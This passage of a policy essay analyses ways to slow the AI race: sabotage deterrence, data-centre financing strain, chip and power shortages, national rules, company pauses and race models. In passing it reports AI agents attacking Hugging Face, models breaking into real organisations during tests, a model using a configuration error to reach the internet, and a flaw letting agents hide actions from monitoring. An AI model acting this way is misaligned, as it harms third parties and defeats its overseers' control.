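Governments now treat AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rendall and colleagues generally doubt that China or the United States would attack, but think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then, there might be little time to go through the earlier steps and give the rival a chance to stop.

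Sabotage is also worth the consequences only to a government that expects total defeat. China would have less reason to attack an American project if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners, or if it could stay close behind by stealing the leading model. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay in defence of MAIM accepts that a small gap in capability reduces the motive for sabotage, but warns that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap.

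An attack could also be a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous model in a particular data centre and fires missiles at it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. They call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

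Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that a race to superintelligence would create the same dangers even without MAIM. They argue that clear warnings and regular talks would at least reduce these dangers. This is a good argument against an unrestrained race, but governments have choices besides racing and threatening sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, cannot say whether a race or a deterrence regime would carry the higher risk of nuclear war.

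### Believing that restraint will be safe

Under nuclear deterrence, a country that does not attack keeps its cities and weapons, whereas under MAIM it has to give up the project it wants to protect. Rehman and colleagues object that stopping would be about as bad for a country as being sabotaged, because it would lose its programme either way. It might therefore continue and hope that the sabotage failed.

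The United States might speed up its project to finish before its rivals could act. Wildeford and Delaney write that it could also threaten massive retaliation, harden AI projects and hide their progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should threaten only the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion. A country could then avoid sabotage by developing AI in safer ways, and would not lose everything by giving up the dangerous methods. Hardening a project against sabotage would confirm its rivals' suspicions. But a country can rely on safer methods for protection only if it knows which projects its rivals would not attack. If the threat is vague, even a careful developer has a reason to hide its work, although the threat may still frighten a reckless one.

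Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also write that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it, so one that does not take superintelligence seriously could stumble into a conflict. They add that a long standoff might lead countries to train AI to outwit and police their rivals, which could make loss of control more likely. But a standoff would also allow more time for safety research, and they do not know which effect would be larger.

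### What it could do to investment

The threat of sabotage is unlikely to reduce AI spending much by itself. MAIM is meant to deter a dangerous use of chips, not their purchase. Amazon and Alibaba could keep building data centres for their customers and later use some of those centres for automated research. If they took the threat seriously, they might spend more on security and spread their computers over more sites. Investors would have a reason to pull out only if they thought an attack was likely.

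Abecassis suggests drawing red lines much earlier, around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, and such limits would affect investment directly. But countries would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI. It would also be harder to believe that a government would risk war over a data centre that mostly serves businesses and consumers.

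The threat of sabotage could be more useful for supporting an agreement, because it would not have to outweigh the whole prize of superintelligence. In RAND's earlier example of two countries with a shared danger of 10, each gets 60 if both are careful, but one that accelerates alone gets 66. If its rival was careful, a country would do better to be careful too as long as it expected to lose more than 6 through sabotage by accelerating. A 10% chance of losing 70 would be enough. To make it careful even when its rival accelerated, the expected loss would have to be above 16. A fairly weak threat could therefore help hold an agreement together even if it could not stop a race that had already begun. This calculation leaves out the risk of war, which could make even a weak threat too dangerous.

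An agreement would also provide much of what MAIM lacks. It could define a violation, give inspectors access and include a promise not to sabotage projects that follow the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe deterrence as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. But an open threat can make an agreement harder to reach. Wildeford and Delaney note that American politicians might portray a deal made under Chinese pressure as giving in to blackmail.

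Two of the three RAND critics have since worked on alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, so their strategy would do little to limit spending directly. Countries with less to fear from coming second would have less reason to attack a rival's project. But if resilience included protecting AI projects from attack, it would undermine MAIM, which works only while those projects remain easy to damage.

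## Limits set by investors, chips and electricity

The AI race could also slow without any government or company deciding to slow it. Investors could stop lending, or shortages of memory chips and electricity could delay new data centres for years. By late 2026 both funding and supplies showed signs of strain, although the largest American companies still planned to spend more in 2027.

### How companies pay for data centres

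Until recently, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid for most of their data centres with cash from advertising, shopping and software. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital expenditure) at $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, so all three had to use savings or raise money from investors.

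They raise much of it by selling bonds. The same four companies and Oracle sold $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026). Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* puts their sales at more than $370 billion by 4 November 2026, about a fifth of that year's record total for American companies with good credit ratings. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites a lower estimate for the five, $228 to 296 billion, but even the low end is nearly twice the 2025 total. Alphabet has also borrowed in euros, yen, pounds and Swiss francs. Bankers told Bloomberg that American investors alone could not finance such plans without sharply higher borrowing costs (*$300 Billion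 AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo*).

A technology company can also leave the borrowing to a separate company, which typically raises the money, owns the data centre and rents it to the technology company. Some of the money comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to borrowers. CNA's *Jitters over AI spending set to grow* describes a $27 billion deal of October 2025 between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital for Meta's biggest data-centre project. Large companies also guarantee the resale value of chips that weaker borrowers offer as security. If a borrower defaults and the chips sell for less than the guaranteed value, the guarantor bears the loss.

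Most of these promises don't count as debt. In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve examined seven large technology companies. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that their guarantees and contract commitments had passed $2 trillion by the second quarter and that leases yet to begin were close to $1 trillion, while their debt was below $1 trillion. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) adds that these obligations have grown faster than the debt. The $3 trillion is a maximum, spread over many years, and a guarantee costs nothing if the borrower pays. Still, the companies could lose much more in a downturn than their debt suggests.

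Large cloud companies and chip makers have also invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy or rent chips from their investors. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, calls this "circular financing". In a speech quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026), he said the smaller firms would eventually have to replace this money with revenue from paying customers.

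### Signs of strain

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that the shortfall grew from $5.9 billion to $9.1 billion in the third quarter. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) notes that a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine accounted for part of this, but free cash flow would have been negative without it. Alphabet still held $265 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of that size every quarter for seven years, and it raised another $41 billion from bonds and shares during the quarter.

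The day after these results, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, erasing $500 billion of market value, according to Chittum. Amazon's fell roughly 7% after its own report a day later. Spending was only part of the reason, because both companies had missed forecasts and Google's search advertising was growing more slowly. Microsoft's shares rose, although it had also increased its quarterly spending. Investors seem to object mainly when spending rises faster than the business that pays for it. One investor told CNA that an Alphabet budget of $300 billion for 2027 "could potentially scare the market".

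Weaker borrowers are under more pressure. In October, the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record of about 3.25% of the amount insured, Reuters reported. The cost of insuring debt from Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia and Meta also reached records, but at much lower levels. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders had become reluctant to take on more AI debt and that borrowers had shelved some planned bond sales. It also cites a warning from the rating agency Moody's that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029.

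The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October 2026, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that about 20 of the 23 market contacts surveyed for the same study (87%) named AI as a risk to the financial system, compared with 50% in the spring.

Barr was "less concerned about direct losses" because debt still finances a limited part of the boom. He worried more that hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money might all have to sell at once. He also said demand might use all the new capacity "and then some", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

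### The revenue needed to pay it back

Suppose companies spend $700 billion on assets that last five years, and want a return of 10% a year. After running costs, such as electricity and staff, the assets must bring in

700 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $185 billion a year.

If running costs take half of revenue, customers have to pay about $369 billion a year. The 50% margin is an assumption, but it is plausible because Google Cloud's operating profit was 36% of its revenue in the third quarter, even after deducting depreciation on its equipment.

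The result depends heavily on how long the assets last. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. The last row of the table uses that split and assumes that the data centres last 20 years.

| Assumption, with a 50% margin | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
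| Five years, no return | $280 billion |
| Five years, 10% return | $369 billion |
| Three years, 10% return | $563 billion |
| Six years for equipment, 20 for buildings, 10% return | $267 billion |

Few companies report AI revenue separately, so Google Cloud's total revenue offers a rough test of whether sales are growing fast enough to justify the spending. Its quarterly revenue rose from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion in a year, which is equivalent to about $62 billion of extra revenue a year. On the five-year assumption with a 10% return, Alphabet would need roughly $106 billion of extra revenue a year to justify its 2026 budget of about $200 billion. It would need only $51 billion at the spending rate of a year earlier, about $24 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's recent growth could therefore justify last year's spending rate, but not yet the 2026 budget.

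This test is too generous because some of Google Cloud's growth came from ordinary cloud services and from selling chips, but also too harsh because Alphabet uses its computers to run its search engine and sell advertising as well. Google Cloud had also signed contracts for $561 billion of future revenue, though some AI developers that sign such contracts will need money from investors to pay for them.

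Each year of investment adds to the revenue companies need. If they invested $700 billion every year, by the fifth year they would need about $1.8 trillion in annual revenue from assets no more than five years old. AI could eventually earn that much, but investors may lose patience first.

### Shortages of memory and power

Shortages of advanced chips and of electricity for data centres may prevent even companies with enough money from spending it. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that both shortages are continuing.

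Memory production is difficult to expand quickly because a new factory takes years to build. Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory also uses about three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. A shortage can raise spending while slowing the race, since companies pay more for the same number of chips.

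Electricity supply takes even longer to expand. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that developers can build a data centre in two to three years, but new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. Some developers avoid the wait by putting gas turbines beside their data centres, but turbine makers also have long backlogs.

Neighbours object to the noise, water use and higher electricity bills they expect from data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns, found that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. A delayed project may still go ahead or move to another county. Projects held up by the pause on data-centre approvals in Texas, where cheap land and power have attracted many developers, may do the same. If more states paused approvals, developers would have fewer places to build. Concerns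 about AI were also a central issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Reuters reports that the Democratic victory made investors worry that construction would slow.

### Different shortages in China and Europe

China has far less trouble with electricity. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which produce less over a year than their capacity suggests, but the difference is still very large.

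Plentiful power partly makes up for China's shortage of good chips, because its companies can run larger numbers of less efficient ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system had about 1.7 times the computing performance of a comparable Nvidia system but used almost four times the power. Huawei's system connects 384 chips and Nvidia's connects 72, so this approach works only if China can make enough chips. Chinese companies are also short of cash. Alibaba's free cash outflow widened in the third quarter as it built more data centres.

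European companies can buy the best chips but pay much more for electricity than American companies, and in some places they cannot get a grid connection. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator effectively refused to connect new ones around Dublin.

A credit crisis in the United States would therefore not slow all three powers equally. China could keep building with state money, but new power stations would help it little without better chips. A memory shortage would come closer to slowing all three equally, although China would probably suffer more because it has less access to foreign memory.

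### What a crash would do

In November 2025, Semafor's *Amazon raises $15B in latest Big Tech bond sale* (2025) noted that the speculative borrowing seen in the railway and fibre-optic bubbles had appeared in AI. Early that year, optimists could still argue that AI differed from earlier investment booms because technology companies were funding it from their profits.

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction nevertheless kept growing until 1847, when it took about 7% of national income. Railway companies had already signed contracts, and they could demand further instalments from shareholders who had only partly paid for their shares. The four American companies' 2026 budgets equal a little over 2% of American GDP, and part of that money goes abroad. But the companies have also signed multi-year contracts, so AI construction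 could continue long after a fall in share prices.

The telecoms boom ended faster. In the late 1990s, American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in fibre-optic cables and other equipment. By 2002 they were using less than 5% of the fibre, and by 2003 they had cut capital spending by roughly half. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing, whose network had cost more than $10 billion. Barr said that the big AI companies' investment and borrowing had not yet passed those of the telecoms boom, but might soon.

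The cables stayed in the ground, and internet companies later used them cheaply. AI chips would lose their value much sooner, but for a few years a crash could leave cheap computing power for universities, safety researchers and developers that take few precautions. Buildings and grid connections would last longer and make it easier to start building again.

A crash would hurt AI developers that rely on outside money more than it would hurt Microsoft or Alphabet. Fewer companies might then compete at the frontier, which usually makes a race safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But a company close to bankruptcy might cut safety testing, which brings in no immediate revenue.

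Governments might take over some of the spending, especially if they feared that a rival would keep going. They would then have more control over the pace and could offer budget cuts in negotiations. However, a data centre the Pentagon paid for would look more threatening to Beijing than one Amazon built for its customers.

### Slower construction, but not necessarily safer AI

A shortage of money or electricity limits how many computers companies can add, but they can still use existing ones to train more dangerous models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only data centres that already existed. A shortage also gives researchers a stronger reason to get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek did when export controls limited its supply.

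Slower growth in compute would still help if safety research continued at the same speed. Developers would have fewer chips for experiments, so any intelligence explosion would probably take longer. But if the shortage affected only the United States, its lead would shrink, and in Armstrong's model the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

These limits are therefore more likely to slow construction than to make AI development safer. They could give safety researchers more time, but companies have no obligation to use it for testing and would have strong reasons to speed up again once money and electricity were available.

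## National rules and voluntary slowdowns by companies

A company or government that chooses to slow AI development can decide which work to stop, whereas a shortage of chips or money slows whatever work needs them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training, and six large companies promised the White House that they would check their models more carefully. The European Union, several American states and China also have binding rules for AI developers. None of these promises or rules limits how fast a company may make its models more capable.

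### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh describe his proposal as slowing AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for others, but evaluators can only observe a company's progress. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing.

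More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter that month, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require. This was a smaller request than the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 letter.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic weakened this commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues behaves the same way, taking fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

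### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless paused some work that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws this revealed.

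In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work without waiting for its competitors. But each lasted only weeks and ended when the company itself judged that it had dealt with the problem. Both companies paused to repair security, and neither promised to develop AI more slowly afterwards.

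### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will also check it, and an independent committee of the company's board will oversee the process.

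The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. This fits the administration's general approach. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump's June order setting up government reviews of frontier models before their release was also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

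The companies received their first deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in the Jerusalem Post, reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. It is too early to judge the audits. The task force's own report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February.

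### The EU AI Act

The EU has the most demanding law for frontier models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and follow a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

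Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, whose revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be around $12 billion, or almost a quarter of its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and this threat might delay some releases.

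However, the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. It exempts research and development before a model's release, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. This is a serious gap if the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, because that work would happen inside the company. The Act also excludes military uses.

The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but governments and companies feared that they would make Europe less competitive, and the technical standards for meeting them were not ready. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The amendment had little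 effect on the pace of the race because it left the main duties for frontier models in place, but it shows that fear of falling behind can weaken an existing law.

### American states and China

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also covers some risks from models that a company uses internally, which the EU law largely does not. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than Alphabet's capital expenditure over three minutes.

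New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, which relies on reporting.

The federal government wants to override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal to replace state laws with a federal framework, without creating a new regulator. The proposal had not become law by July 2026. If Congress passed it while federal safety checks remained voluntary, American developers could face fewer binding safety rules than they do now.

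China regulates AI services before they reach the public. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots that could influence public opinion and submit security assessments, which deal largely with political content. Later rules require labels on AI-generated material and, since July 2026, have restricted services that imitate human companions. Registration can delay a launch, but the 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train and use a more powerful model internally without this approval, just as a European one can under the AI Act.

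### A model of three competing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how much faster companies develop AI when they compete. Gan follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. Capability research makes the company's models stronger, and stronger models speed up this research. The companies' compute also doubles every six months.

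In the model, danger comes both from using a powerful AI and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of it, using 5% of a lab's compute, cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slower lab therefore reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, although it also spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, delay usually reduces the total danger because the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

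A catastrophe at any one of three competing labs would destroy the future profits of all three. If one lab slows down, all three become safer, but that lab considers only its own benefit, which is a third of the total. It also gives up some of its chance of becoming the commercial leader. A rule that slowed every lab equally would leave each lab's chance of becoming the leader unchanged.

Gan expresses this as a minimum benefit that delay must bring. Suppose that one more month of delay by every lab would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by V. A single lab accepts another month only if

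V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, π is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning. In the main example, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is one half. The minimum is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the minimum is only r, or 0.25%. The labs would therefore gain from many months of delay that none of them would accept alone.

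The table gives some of Gan's results when racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
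| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

### How far to trust the 69 months

Gan's paper has not been peer reviewed, and he calls its numbers an illustrative scenario. The 18 months are an assumption. He took that figure and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose κ so that three racing labs would use half of their compute, the share that produces an 18-month takeoff. The paper therefore calculates how much slower the labs would go under a common rule if his assumptions about the race were right, but it offers no evidence that a race would take 18 months.

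The 69-month figure also depends on what the labs are assumed to care about. In the model, they ignore income from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose little except time by stopping nearly all capability research. Real companies would want better models to sell long before the takeoff ended. Slower progress would also deprive the public of some benefits, but a catastrophe would harm the public far beyond the companies' lost profits. The model leaves out both of these effects on the public, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

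In Gan's model, if the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. If the risk at full speed is below roughly 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. Gan replies that these surveys cover many possible futures, whereas he models a fast takeoff, which should be more dangerous than average. His argument is reasonable, but it does not establish a risk of 25% or 75%.

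The general mechanism is more credible than the numbers. A company that considers only its own profits has too little reason to protect its rivals, and it will go faster if speed helps it win. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh make different assumptions but also find that competition can lead developers to take more risk than they would choose together.

### Why the Accord leaves the race as fast as before

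The Accord does not limit how much compute a company may devote to capability research. In Gan's model, each lab therefore still requires a benefit of 8.3% to accept another month of delay, and the race continues at the same speed.

The audits could still make the race safer by leading companies to do more safety research. In the model, if every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54%. The labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75% of their compute, because the lower danger would give each less reason to wait. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The Accord does not require companies to use 25% of their compute for safety, and the model does not measure how well the Accord's audits would work.

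Making the Accord legally binding would not change this result, because a law with the same content would still let each company set its own pace. A voluntary pledge to go slower would also fail, because each company would gain by breaking it.

Restraint by one company helps somewhat. If one of Gan's three labs cut its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That drop is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. The rivals slow down because they have one fewer serious competitor, but if the prize were less valuable, they could respond to mild restraint by speeding up. On these numbers, Anthropic was right that pausing alone would leave most of the danger in place, but wrong if it thought a pause would achieve nothing.

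Gan finds one other way to slow the labs as much as a common rule would, which is for every lab to immediately publish all its discoveries about capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, and racing would bring no commercial advantage. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this, since companies publish late and keep much of their research private. Full publication would also give the discoveries to foreign competitors.

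### When a national rule increases the danger

A common rule for American labs would not bind Chinese ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a second unreviewed paper, adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind and never slows down. The follower learns from the leader's discoveries as well as its own research, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If the leader's labs adopted the very slow pace that suits them at home, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

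Gan then compares several rules that the leading country could adopt alone. For the first column of results, Gan assumes that all danger ends when either country completes its takeoff, for instance because the winner's AI can prevent disasters elsewhere. For the second, the assumption is that the danger lasts until both have finished.

| The leader's policy | Global chance of catastrophe if danger ends with the first to finish | If danger lasts until both finish |
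|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% of compute for safety, no limit on capability research | 57% | 99% |
| Research must use models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |

With a foreign rival racing, the last two rules raise the global risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes. They slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when its AI is already very capable. This gives the follower time to reach a similar level, so both countries spend longer operating dangerous AI, and the follower has learned less about safety. A government that considers only its own labs could miss this, because without a rival the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule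 on older models lowers it to 68%.

A pause near the start of the takeoff works better because both countries' AI is less dangerous then. In the model, however, a 12-month pause uses up the leader's entire lead over its rival. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work at the critical moment. If that moment comes late in the takeoff, slowing down may leave two powerful and poorly controlled systems instead of one.

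The results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish makes everyone safe. In the second column, which drops this assumption, the global risk is at least 86% under every policy, and the rules that raise the risk in the first column make little difference. Gan based the follower's lag and catch-up time on the same AI Futures Project example and assumed that the follower would learn about safety half as fast as the leader. The results are therefore a reason to test national rules against other countries' likely responses, not a forecast that a particular law would cause harm.

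### Would pacing protect the largest companies?

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Leaders of several top AI companies support pacing, and agreeing to slow down together might let them keep their positions while spending less on research. Gan's common rule sets the pace that maximises the labs' combined profits, so a cartel might choose the same pace.

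Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller developers were unhappy because the government had not published its rules for frontier models. The White House had just discussed regulation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. A small company will find it harder to prepare for rules it cannot see, and an audit costs it a larger share of its revenue.

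Supporters of pacing can reply that a limit on the most capable models restrains the leaders most and gives others time to catch up. Lawmakers can also spare small companies, as California does by reserving its strictest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, which would more clearly harm customers. He accepts that even exempting pacing from competition law could do harm, and that regular meetings of the Accord's signatories may raise antitrust concerns.

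The critics have a good case against letting the largest companies write private rules for their own industry. Public rules and independent auditors would address many of their objections. But more competition would not necessarily make AI safer. In Gan's example, going from two racing labs to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. A government that wanted both more competitors and a slower race would therefore still need a rule that bound all of them.

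## Talks and treaties between the powers

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what it could build. A treaty could do more than the national rules and company promises described so far, because it could bind developers in both countries at once. Rival powers have limited an expensive arms race before, most clearly in the 1920s.

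### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large fleets of new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). None could easily afford them. Britain was deep in debt, the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme, and Japan spent almost a third of its national budget on its navy in 1921. That November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, both finished and under construction, if the others made similar cuts.

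Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the signatories also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams, so Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes knew how far it would give way. Japan settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder.

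Battleships suited such a treaty because they took years to build in known shipyards, where a foreign attaché could count them. Japan's naval spending fell by about half by the mid-1920s. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit the number, so the navies began building cruisers of that size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a cap on numbers. The London Naval Treaty set one in 1930, allowing the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12.

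Many Japanese officers considered the lower ratio a humiliation, and their influence grew after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality in 1934, and the United States and Britain refused. That December, Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

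A similar treaty on AI would appeal less to finance ministries. Taxpayers paid for the battleships of 1921, whereas American companies pay for most AI data centres and expect to profit from them, so a limit would save the US Treasury very little. It might appeal more to companies whose free cash flow has turned negative, since each could spend less without falling behind the others.

The powers would also struggle to agree on a ratio. On the 2025 figures, the United States had about five times as much AI computing performance as China. Beijing would be unlikely to accept that ratio for long, or Washington to accept equality. If a treaty capped only compute, developers would work harder on improving algorithms, much as the navies turned to cruisers.

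### Nuclear weapons and the danger of openness

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to foreign inspectors and to losing its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

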